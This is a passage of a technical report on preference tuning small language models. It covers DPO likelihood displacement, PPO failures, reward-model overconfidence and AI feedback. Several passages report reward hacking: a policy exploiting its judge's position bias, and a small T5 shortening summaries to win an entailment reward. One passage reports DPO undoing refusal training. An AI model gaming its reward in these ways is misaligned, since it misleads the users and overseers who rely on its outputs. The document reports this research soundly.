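Over-optimization and the advantage of fresh samples appear in both decoder-only and encoder-decoder models, although no experiment has compared matched models. This does not establish that the numbers measured for either effect transfer between architectures.

| Shape | Encoder-decoder evidence | Decoder-only evidence | What to refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rises, then falls with KL | T5, 770M and 3B | GPT-3, Pythia, Qwen3 | position and height of the peak |
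| Policies of different sizes peak at similar KL | T5, 770M and 3B | GPT-3, but not Pythia with DPO | the KL budget |
| Larger reward models tolerate more optimization | none | GPT-3 proxies, 3M to 3B | $\beta$ for each reward model |
| Fresh samples beat fixed ones | T5, 770M to 11B | Llama 3.1 8B | size of the gap, how often to resample |
| The peak grows with the logarithm of the data | none | Qwen3 proxies, 0.6B to 4B | $a$ and $b$ |

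A KL budget is the least safe number to copy from one model to another. KL adds up over tokens, so 10 nats over a 300-word chat answer is a much smaller change per word than 10 nats over a 30-word summary. Tang and colleagues warn that KL values aren't comparable even between their 770-million and 3-billion-parameter policies, because each is measured from a different SFT model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward.

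Tang and colleagues plotted T5's curves but didn't fit a formula to them, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ appear to be unknown for encoder-decoder models. Estimating them for best-of-n would take little compute. A developer could generate 256 summaries of each article with a T5 summarizer, use the small reward model to pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and score the picks with a much stronger judge. Dividing the formula by $d$ gives $R/d = \alpha - \beta d$, so a line fitted to the four values of $R/d$ plotted against $d$ has intercept $\alpha$ and slope $-\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the horizontal axis is $\log d$ instead, and the points have to come from checkpoints of a training run.

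## Why does training fail, and does it fail more often in small encoder-decoder models?

PPO training of small models fails easily, but there is no good evidence that encoder-decoder models fail more often than decoder-only ones. Nobody seems to have compared failure rates in matched models of the two kinds. Likelihood displacement occurs in both kinds. The best-documented PPO failures come from decoder-only models, and most of their causes, such as rounding errors and badly scaled rewards, don't depend on the architecture.

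### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred output becomes less likely, and this happens often. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the margin between preferred and rejected outputs by making the rejected ones less likely rather than the preferred ones more likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on how both probabilities tend to fall towards zero.

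*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al.) reduces the problem to one prompt, a question about whether the model agrees with a statement, and one pair of single-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and made "No" and "Never" more likely.

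Other researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with a single example and in models that had skipped SFT. It also doesn't seem to be specific to small models. The largest fall Razin and colleagues list, from 0.99 to 0.03, was in Llama-3-8B, the largest model they tested.

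Their explanation starts from the last layer, which scores each token by multiplying the model's internal vector by an output vector belonging to that token. A DPO step moves the internal vector along the difference between the two answers' output vectors, so whatever the answers have in common cancels out. In a made-up example with two dimensions, "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −1). The first number stands for negation. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), which contains no negation at all. A step of length 1 in that direction changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become about 0.75, 0.02 and 0.24. The loss has improved because "No" is now further ahead of "Never", but "Yes" has gained the most. (Real training changes the output vectors too.)

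For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score they call CHES:

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the internal vector from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred output, and $h^l_k$ is the same for the rejected output. They ranked the pairs in a chat dataset by this score and trained separate models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. Preferred outputs lost more probability when the training pairs had higher scores. Pal and colleagues had earlier suggested that this loss came from pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits, but the number of edits barely predicted it in this test.

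Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, reach a similar condition from the gradients. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities, a DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the preferred output's log-probability therefore changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

This is negative when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected output's gradient is longer. For example, if the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the preferred output's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one's by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both outputs become less likely while the gap between their log-probabilities grows. In a run on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a decoder-only model with 500 million parameters, the preferred output's log-probability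 rose slowly at first and then fell, and the expression changed sign accordingly.

Neither explanation depends on how the model reads its input. An encoder-decoder model also chooses tokens by multiplying the decoder's internal vector by each token's output vector. The effect does occur in these models, since preferred outputs became less likely in all of Tang and colleagues' T5 experiments. It might be even worse in summarization and translation than in chat, because two translations of one sentence usually share most of their content. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have computed CHES scores for an encoder-decoder model, although doing so takes only one pass over the data.

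### Where the probability goes and how to keep it

Displacement does little harm if the probability goes to outputs as good as the preferred one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single training step also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred output. If training affects similar texts in this way, making a rejected summary less likely will also make a preferred summary that resembles it less likely, along with paraphrases of the preferred summary.

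Jian and colleagues tested where DPO moves probability, using the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from the Qwen model and ran DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the omitted answer. A small model whose most likely output is bad could therefore become more likely to produce it.

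Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs resembled a choice between "No" and "Never". Refusal rates fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding a supervised term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores led to even higher refusal rates.

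*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO tends to hurt mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. Translation also allows fewer acceptable answers than open-ended chat, so displacement should do more harm there. Agrawal and colleagues' results on Tower fit this prediction: DPO alone lowered chrF, and adding a supervised term restored it.

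A supervised term is the easiest remedy to add to an encoder-decoder model, and SLiC-HF and CRPO already include one. Jian and colleagues combine supervised training with a penalty that applies when the rejected output's gradient has a larger norm than the preferred output's. Whatever the remedy, developers should record the preferred outputs' log-probability during training, because it can fall even while the loss and the margin improve. TRL records it by default.

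### Outputs that keep getting longer

Summaries from the direct variant of SLiC-HF kept growing on T5-Large, and the smaller Pythia models in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments also relied heavily on length. One cause is that log-probabilities add up over tokens. Suppose training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02 nats. A preferred summary of 60 tokens gains 1.2 nats and a rejected one of 40 tokens gains 0.8, so the margin improves even though the model has learned nothing about good summaries. If people usually prefer the longer summary, making long outputs more likely is an easy way to lower the loss. Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models both sum log-probabilities over tokens, so this problem should transfer.

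TRL has one loss option that divides by the number of tokens and another that gives less weight to tokens beyond the length the two outputs share. Length normalization also has risks. SimPO, which uses it, did much worse than DPO in Li's tests at 1.5 billion parameters, though SimPO also drops the reference model, which may have contributed. On T5, training on the model's own samples was enough to stabilize output length.

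Pairs in which the rejected output is longer can instead cause displacement. Razin and colleagues found that these pairs tend to have high CHES scores, because the internal vectors of different outputs nearly always point in broadly similar directions, and a longer rejected output adds more of them to the score's first term. Choosing pairs of similar length might therefore reduce both length growth and displacement.

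### PPO on models with 70 to 410 million parameters

The most systematic study of PPO failures in small models is by Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They trained five decoder-only models (three Pythia and two SmolLM2) to continue a text from a prompt, using three datasets: simple children's stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia (Wikitext-103). Each of the 15 model-dataset combinations went through SFT on 10,000 examples, reward modelling and 250 steps of PPO, with nearly identical settings. The whole project took about 16 GPU-hours.

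The preferred output was always real text, and a program made the rejected one by cutting the text off mid-clause, shuffling its sentences or substituting a continuation from another example. No people compared outputs. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to detect broken text, which is a much cruder skill than telling a good summary from a very good one.

Haque and colleagues identified three failures that they could reproduce.

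**Frozen weights.** The runs used LoRA, so only the small added matrices were meant to change. But when the SFT model's matrices were passed to TRL's PPO trainer, some versions of the software froze them along with the original weights. Training appeared to run normally because the policy still generated outputs and the program still computed a loss, but no weight changed. Merging the SFT matrices into the main weights and attaching new ones initialized to zero fixed the problem. The merged model also served as the reference model.

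This bug doesn't depend on a model's size or architecture, so it could also affect an encoder-decoder model trained with the same software. It can mislead researchers because the unchanged reward looks just like evidence that PPO doesn't work on small models. Comparing a few weights before and after the first update would catch it.

**Numerical overflow.** In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, PPO's probability ratios exceeded a million within the first few steps when the computation used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory but has only about two to three significant decimal digits. Haque and colleagues blame subtracting two nearly equal log-probabilities, which can lose most of that precision.

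Rounding the final log-probabilities can't be the whole explanation. Near −5, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart, so rounding would change a token's ratio by around 3%. A ratio of a million requires a log-probability difference of nearly 14 nats, so larger errors must arise earlier in the computation. The exact cause is unclear, but Haque and colleagues' remedy was to use 32-bit numbers throughout the PPO stage and keep bfloat16 for SFT and reward modelling.

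A few extreme rewards can make the policy **collapse into incoherent text** by pushing it towards outputs to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. Haque and colleagues rescaled the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1 and cut off values beyond 3. They also skipped any small batch whose average probability ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers.

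Tests that removed some of the remedies covered only the smallest model and TinyStories. With the SFT matrices passed straight to the trainer, the reward didn't change. With the matrices unfrozen by hand and no reference model, training crashed on the first small batch. Training finished only with the full set of remedies. The crashed run lacked several remedies at once, so it doesn't show which of them was essential.

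All 15 runs finished with the remedies in place. The table shows how much PPO changed the average reward, with the SFT model's perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | −0.08 (51.4) | −0.19 (70.3) | −0.06 (115.1) |
| SmolLM2, 135M | +0.23 (7.0) | −0.19 (18.8) | +0.02 (24.4) |
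| Pythia, 160M | +0.24 (13.5) | −0.20 (29.4) | +0.04 (53.5) |
| SmolLM2, 360M | +0.72 (5.3) | 0.00 (12.7) | +0.27 (16.7) |
| Pythia, 410M | +1.36 (6.5) | −0.26 (16.2) | −1.04 (25.4) |

Each combination has its own reward scale, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared across the table. Three gains were statistically significant: those of both larger models on TinyStories, and that of SmolLM2-360M on Wikitext-103. The last would not be significant after correcting for 15 tests. The only significant loss was Pythia-410M's on Wikitext-103. Even the best run had an estimated win rate of only 60% against its SFT version, and that estimate comes from the same reward model whose scores PPO was optimizing.

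Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO helps a small model when its SFT version is fluent (perplexity below 20) and the reward is informative, and that parameter count matters less. Every gain above 0.2 came from a model below that perplexity threshold, but three of the eight combinations below it gained nothing. All three were on news articles, the closest of the three collections to what most small summarizers handle. An uninformative reward might explain why these three gained nothing. The two largest models also produced all the significant gains, so the data don't separate the effects of fluency and size well.

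The threshold itself shouldn't be copied to a T5 summarizer, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and a summary is easier to predict when the model has the article. The more general point, that PPO has few good outputs to reinforce if the SFT model writes badly, probably holds for both architectures.

### Poor value functions and overconfident reward models

Low precision also caused problems in a larger model. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used PPO as a baseline for Reddit summarization with the decoder-only Pythia-1B. At low precision, the policy could collapse because the value function didn't fit the rewards accurately. They switched PPO to 32-bit numbers but kept bfloat16 for DPO and their own method.

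This can happen, for example, when updates are too small to change the stored weights. If a program stores the weights themselves in bfloat16, a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a typical update is about a hundred times smaller, so rounding discards it. Many programs avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights.

The other collapse Xu and colleagues describe came from the reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Anthropic's dialogue data, using reward models trained for one, two or three passes over the comparisons. When the reward model was overconfident, the KL penalty stopped working and the policy repeated high-reward tokens. They chose the reward model from the first pass, which was right 72.1% of the time.

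Overconfidence has this effect because the optimal policy depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$. If further training triples every difference between scores, the reward model ranks outputs as before, but the optimal policy becomes the one that the original scores would give with a coefficient of $\beta/3$. A coefficient of 0.05 then acts like one of 0.017. Rescaling the rewards, as Haque and colleagues did, removes this effect, but it also magnifies noise when the outputs in a batch are about equally good.

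This argument holds for any architecture because the formula applies to all of them. The precision problems should also carry over, since rounding depends on the number format and not on attention masks. Zhang and colleagues found encoder-decoder models less stable in pretraining, so these models might be somewhat more sensitive to rounding. But Chen and colleagues used PPO successfully on BART-large, so collapse isn't inevitable. For PPO on a small T5, 32-bit numbers are an easy precaution.

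Xu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on how far each method's policy can fall short of the best one. The PPO bound grows with the reward model's error, and the DPO bound grows with the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the compared outputs. The DPO bound is a theoretical reason to be cautious about running DPO on a small T5 with a chat model's outputs.

### Can a small T5 be a reward model?

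Zhao and colleagues couldn't train T5 reward models smaller than 11 billion parameters reliably, while Tang and colleagues used preference models with 770 million throughout. Since both groups used T5, neither the architecture nor the size can fully explain the difference. Their training recipes and labels differed in several ways:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | people | an 11-billion-parameter T5 |
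| Learning rate | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$, after a gradual warm-up |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 |

The settings in Zhao and colleagues' column are for their large reward models, and they don't describe what they tried on smaller ones. If they used the same settings, the learning rate of $10^{-3}$ is an obvious possible cause of the failure. Tang and colleagues also started from a model that had gone through SFT on the same kind of outputs.

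The source of the labels also matters, because a single model labels more consistently than a group of people, and a larger T5's labels may be easier for a smaller T5 to imitate. Tang and colleagues measured their preference models' accuracy on the training data and against the larger model's labels, so it is weak evidence of agreement with people. Their experiments show that a 770-million-parameter T5 can learn preferences well enough to improve a policy of the same size, but not that it can learn reliably from noisy human comparisons. Chen and colleagues' BART-large reward model did learn from human labels, but on a narrow task with carefully trained annotators.

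Tang and colleagues also found a failure specific to models that compare two outputs. Their preference model slightly favoured an output because of its position in the pair, even though they had randomized the order in training, and the policy learned to exploit this. They fixed this by scoring each pair in both orders and using the difference. Anyone using a small T5 as a judge should probably do the same.

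Training a 770-million-parameter T5 on the original human comparisons at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, with a warm-up and several random seeds, would show whether the learning rate caused the failure.

### Learning rates and β

| Model | Method | Learning rate | β or margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (Zhao and colleagues) | SLiC-HF | $10^{-5}$ | margin of 1 |
| T5-Large (Tang and colleagues) | IPO | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 |
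| NLLB-1.3B (Cui and colleagues) | DPO with LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 |
| Decoder-only, TRL's defaults (Hugging Face) | DPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 |
| Decoder-only, TRL's advice (Hugging Face) | DPO with LoRA | about $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Xu and colleagues) | PPO | $10^{-7}$ | 0.05 |

The two T5 rates are ten times TRL's default, and the NLLB rate is ten times TRL's recommended rate for LoRA. Encoder-decoder models don't necessarily need higher rates, though, since Al Nahian and Kavuluru used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO on T5, half of TRL's default. The optimizers may also differ. T5's original recipe used Adafactor, which can scale each update to the size of the weights, while TRL defaults to AdamW, which doesn't. The same learning rate can therefore change the weights by different amounts.

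The usual β of 0.1 seems to transfer better, though its meaning depends on the loss. In TRL's version of the hinge loss, β is the reciprocal of the margin, so SLiC-HF's margin of 1 corresponds to a β of 1. Reproducing SLiC-HF on T5 with TRL's default β of 0.1 would be much more aggressive than the original, because training would keep pushing the two outputs apart until the gap reached 10 nats.

Learning rate and β also have different effects in DPO. Optimizers like AdamW divide out the overall scale of the gradient, so early in training a smaller β hardly changes the step size. Instead, β mainly determines how far training goes before a pair loses its influence. A pair has about 12% of the maximum weight at a margin of 2, which takes a gap of 2 nats if β is 1, but 20 nats if β is 0.1.

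Searching over the learning rate takes little compute for a small model. Tang and colleagues tried rates from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and β from 0.1 to 1 for their offline runs. Given Al Nahian and Kavuluru's choice, a search on T5 should probably extend down to $5 \times 10^{-7}$. PPO needs a search too. Xu and colleagues tried three learning rates on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the lowest gave the most stable training.

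### Software support has moved away from encoder-decoder models

TRL's DPO trainer doesn't accept encoder-decoder models, though TRL once supported PPO on them. Version 0.12 replaced the original PPO trainer with a new one of the same name, according to the release notes (*Major and breaking changes*). PPO is no longer among the stable trainers listed in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, which cover SFT, DPO, reward modelling and the reinforcement-learning methods RLOO and GRPO. One alternative is EasyDeL, which has an encoder-decoder setting for DPO.

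Hugging Face decides which experimental trainers become stable by weighing the work of maintaining them against how much they are used. Few people preference-tune encoder-decoder models, so the maintainers probably have little reason to support them, and the lack of support likely makes such experiments even rarer.

Most newer methods never had a trainer that supports T5, so the scarcity of recent T5 results doesn't mean that people tried these methods and failed. Much of the best evidence comes from Google researchers using their own T5X software, and outsiders can't reproduce it just by changing the model name in a standard script.

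Published failures are also harder to interpret. A new DPO trainer written for BART loses TRL's safeguards, such as switching off dropout and logging the preferred outputs' probabilities, and an old version of TRL may have bugs that later versions fixed. A failed run should therefore count as evidence against encoder-decoder models only if the same code works on a small decoder-only model.

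## Does AI feedback work for small models?

AI feedback has improved encoder-decoder summarizers with as few as 220 million parameters, but the feedback came from much larger models. Small size can limit both the judge, which compares or scores outputs, and the policy, which learns from those judgements. It limits the judge more: in a recent test, models of up to 3 billion parameters that judged answers without special training did about as well as guessing, or worse. A small policy can learn a lot from a large judge, though it sometimes scores well in ways that readers don't value. SLiC-HF's ranking model learned from human comparisons, so its success doesn't show whether AI judgements are good enough on their own.

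### Turning a judge's answer into a label

The claim that AI feedback can match human feedback comes largely from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024). For summarization, their AI judge receives instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries. It writes out its reasoning and then has to name the better summary, "1" or "2". The method rescales the probabilities of those two tokens to add up to 1. For example, if "1" has a probability of 0.48 and "2" has 0.12, they become 0.8 and 0.2.

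To cancel any bias towards one position, Lee and colleagues ask twice, as Tang and colleagues did, swapping the order the second time. Let $p_1$ be the judge's probability for summary A when A comes first, and $p_2$ its probability for A when A comes second. The label is the average, $q = (p_1 + p_2)/2$, and the reward model minimizes

$$-q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

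This loss is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$. If the judge gives A 0.8 when it is shown first and 0.4 when it is shown second, then $q$ is 0.6 and the reward model learns a small gap of about 0.41. If the judge always gives the first summary 0.9, then $q$ is 0.5 and the gap is zero. Swapping the order therefore stops the policy from learning the judge's position bias, but it can't recover any preference between the summaries that the bias hid.

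### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee and colleagues trained policies from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of three Google models in the study, and used the largest, PaLM 2 L, as the judge. For comparison, they trained other policies on human judgements, and people then rated the results.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate against SFT | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
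| Helpful dialogue, win rate against SFT | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of harmless answers | 88% | 76% |

The SFT model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. People chose the AI-feedback policy over the human-feedback policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue.

More than half of the tuned policies' lead over SFT in summarization came from length. Both policies wrote about 160 characters per summary, while the SFT model wrote 132. Adjusting for length affects both kinds of feedback equally, so they still perform about equally well. However, the reward model trained on AI labels was less accurate, agreeing with people on 74.2% of held-out summary pairs, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label cost 6 cents from GPT-4 and 67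 cents from a person.

### What happens as the judge shrinks?

Lee and colleagues also tried smaller judges on the summaries:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Chose the same position after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

The paper gives no parameter counts, so even PaLM 2 XS may have more than 3 billion. The test also used only pairs on which the human annotator was confident, which makes all three judges look better than they would on ordinary pairs.

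A rough calculation suggests that position bias accounts for most of the smallest judge's weakness. If its labels are right half the time on pairs where it picks the same position after the responses are swapped, it must be right about 79% of the time on the remaining pairs to reach 62.7% overall. The same calculation gives 84% for the largest judge. If the assumption roughly holds, a developer with a small judge could get much more accurate labels by discarding the pairs on which it contradicts itself.

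*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) supports this idea. In its experiments, training on only a weak model's most confident labels worked better than training on the full set of human annotations. The paper's method, which weights each pair by the weak model's confidence, beat standard DPO trained on all the human annotations while using 20% of them.

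Labels from a weak judge can still produce a good policy. When PaLM 2 XS judged summaries for a policy of its own size, people preferred that policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. After adjusting for length, both figures were 59%. One reason may be that a reward model averages over many thousands of labels, so random mistakes partly cancel while consistent biases remain. The reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did, although the two were tested on different pairs.

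Lee and colleagues got even better results when they skipped the reward model and had PaLM 2 XS score each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting policy to SFT 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. In helpful dialogue, the same model served as both the judge and the starting policy, and the tuned policy still won 66% of comparisons.

Judging is much harder for the small models that most developers could run cheaply. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decoder-only models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on picking the best of four answers, where guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 17% when they rated answers one at a time, 20% when they compared pairs and 21% when they ranked all four together. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, the best result was 25.9%, from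 Qwen3 1.7B. One model scored 1.7% when comparing pairs, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable verdict.

Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model guess the instruction from the answer. The reward is the F1 word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. For example, if the instruction was "list three causes of inflation" and the model guesses "explain the causes of inflation", three of the five words in each match, so the reward is 0.6. An answer about cooking would get close to zero. This method raised average accuracy to 34.5%, but most of the improvement came from spotting off-topic answers, where accuracy reached 59.6%, compared with 27.9% for judging factual accuracy. The method would probably do little for a summarizer, whose outputs are nearly all on topic and differ in whether the details are right.

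These were general-purpose models following a prompt. A small model trained on comparisons can learn to judge one narrow task, as Tang and colleagues' T5 and Chen and colleagues' BART-large did.

### Small models that criticize themselves

Constitutional methods often use one model to both write answers and judge them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's original version, a model trained to be helpful writes an answer, criticizes it according to a written principle and revises it, sometimes several times. The revised answers become training data, and a later stage uses AI comparisons as preference labels. Even in the original experiments, the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

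A smaller model has more trouble with AI feedback. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3 8B and reports a 40% improvement in harmlessness with a 9% loss of helpfulness. The model also showed signs of collapse, which the paper attributes to revisions too poor to train on. It suggests having a stronger model check and clean up the revisions before training.

Self-critique can work better in some models than in others of similar size. Chacón Menke (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after removing their safety training. The Llama-based models became much less harmful, while Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved less. All four are decoder-only and more than twice the size of the largest model counted as small in this report. A T5 fine-tuned only to summarize has never learned to write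 a critique, so it would need a separate judge.

### Better feedback or a better teacher?

A large model can also help a small one by writing answers for it to copy. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue that many reported gains from AI feedback would disappear if developers first fine-tuned on answers written by the same model that gives the feedback. In the usual open-source recipe, GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so any improvement could come from GPT-4's involvement rather than from preference tuning.

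The experiments compared AI feedback with plain SFT on several decoder-only chat models, using one set of prompts. The feedback pipeline used 10% of the prompts for SFT and 90% for DPO with GPT-4's judgements. With GPT-3.5 as the SFT teacher, feedback usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But plain SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that pipeline for every model, even though GPT-4 was also the evaluator. When GPT-4 also wrote the pipeline's SFT answers, its feedback added little or no gain. The results were similar with Claude in GPT-4's place.

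One explanation is that preference tuning only reweights outputs the policy might already produce, and a weak policy rarely produces a very good one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers typically rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training the student to copy the teacher led to a higher average reward than training it with feedback on its own answers.

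The policy's pretraining also mattered. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after DPO on pairs that included its own outputs, and 47.6% when Mistral 7B's outputs replaced them. Mistral 7B won 71.1% with its own outputs and 68.5% with Llama's. The two models are the same size, so parameter count doesn't explain why Mistral benefited so much more.

This critique limits what one can conclude from Lee and colleagues. Their SFT summarizer learned from summaries written by Reddit users. Those summaries were weak examples, since people preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to them 79% of the time. Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy on summaries written by PaLM 2 L, so their result shows that AI judgements can replace human ones, but not that judging is the best use of a large model. The critique applies less to the dialogue experiment in which a model judged its own outputs, because no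 stronger teacher was involved.

### T5 with an entailment model as judge

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained T5 summarizers on BBC articles using an 11-billion-parameter T5 as the judge. The judge checks whether an article supports a summary, and the reward is the log-probability of a yes answer. This isn't preference tuning in the strict sense, because the judge scores one summary at a time, but the last step is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in RLHF.

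Each reference summary was the article's opening sentence, which had been removed from the input. Earlier work had found that the rest of the article supported only about 20% of these summaries, so they were poor examples of accurate summarization. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on them wrote summaries that the judge accepted 63.9% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 94.7%. Human raters were much stricter, but they saw almost the same improvement in percentage points, from 27.3% of summaries fully supported to 56.6%. They also found that the summaries captured the main idea more often after reinforcement learning (78.0%, up from 61.6%).

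The same judge helped far less when it was used only to filter the SFT data than when it supplied the reward, perhaps because even the references it accepted were often flawed. When Roit and colleagues trained only on those accepted references, raters found 31.3% of the summaries fully supported.

The size of the trained model affected how it earned the reward. Roit and colleagues trained models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters with the same settings, and the judge accepted far more summaries at all three sizes. The two larger models kept their summaries at about the same length, but the smallest cut them to half the length of the references, because a summary with fewer details has fewer that can be wrong.

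Roit and colleagues suggest that small policies generalize less well, and that a small reference model is worse at penalizing uninformative summaries. But the smallest model may have been at a disadvantage because it shared one group of settings with larger models. In their main results, a 220-million-parameter model raised its acceptance rate from 52.4% to 79.9%, while the average length of its summaries fell only from 20.5 to 17.7 tokens. Raters found 38.3% of summaries from a tuned 220-million-parameter model fully supported, compared with 27.3% for the 11-billion-parameter SFT model.

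A policy trained on AI feedback can't learn to correct errors that the judge model misses. Most of the remaining errors in the best model's summaries were small additions, such as a person's job title that was true but not in the article. The judge had accepted most of these additions, possibly because the facts were in its training data.

### BART, GPT-4 and human readers

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, first trained BART, which has about 350 million parameters, on about 10,000 news summaries written by GPT-3.5. They then trained it either on more summaries written by a large model or on that model's rankings of eight candidate summaries. The two options cost about the same in API fees.

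The ranking loss resembles SLiC-HF's hinge loss, with a margin that depends on rank. For candidates $S_i$ and $S_j$, with $S_i$ ranked higher, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; \log \pi_\theta(S_j \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(S_i \mid x) + \log 2(j-i)\big)$$

BART must make each summary at least twice as probable as the next one in the ranking, and the best of eight at least 14 times as probable as the worst. A supervised term also trains BART on the large model's own summary, so BART learns from that model's writing as well as its ranking.

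The researchers themselves compared summaries of 50 articles without knowing which system wrote each one. They preferred the BART trained on GPT-4's rankings to the BART trained only to copy GPT-4, by 39 wins to 17, with ties counting as wins for both. This differs from what Sharma and colleagues found on chat models, probably because BART had already learned from a strong teacher and so had good candidates to rank. The ranking loss was also added to the copying loss rather than replacing it.

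Human and AI judges disagreed about how close BART had come to GPT-3.5:

| BART's training | BART's wins | GPT-3.5's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference summaries | 2 | 49 |
| Copying GPT-4 | 18 | 35 |
| Copying Llama 2 7B | 18 | 38 |
| Copying Llama 2 7B, plus ranked candidates | 25 | 28 |

These are the experts' verdicts. GPT-4 preferred the last BART to GPT-3.5, while the experts put it slightly behind, though a difference of three wins could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the BART models trained on GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's rankings to its own summaries. Crowd workers compared the BART trained on GPT-4's rankings with GPT-3.5 on 100 articles and favoured GPT-3.5 by 61 to 39.

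None of these judges was very reliable. GPT-4's verdict changed about half the time when the order of the two summaries was reversed, and the experts agreed with one another only 55% of the time. Liu, Shi and colleagues advise against relying on AI judges alone to compare systems of similar quality. But the improvement over the original BART is far too large to be noise.

The BART model whose summaries GPT-4 preferred to GPT-3.5's was trained on 280,000 Llama 2 summaries, and an automatic metric ranked its candidate summaries by how closely their content matched Llama 2's. Over-optimization against GPT-4 can't explain the result, because the training used no GPT-4 judgements. GPT-4 may instead favor features that large models' summaries share, which BART could have learned by copying Llama 2.

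### When a student learns only the judge's tastes

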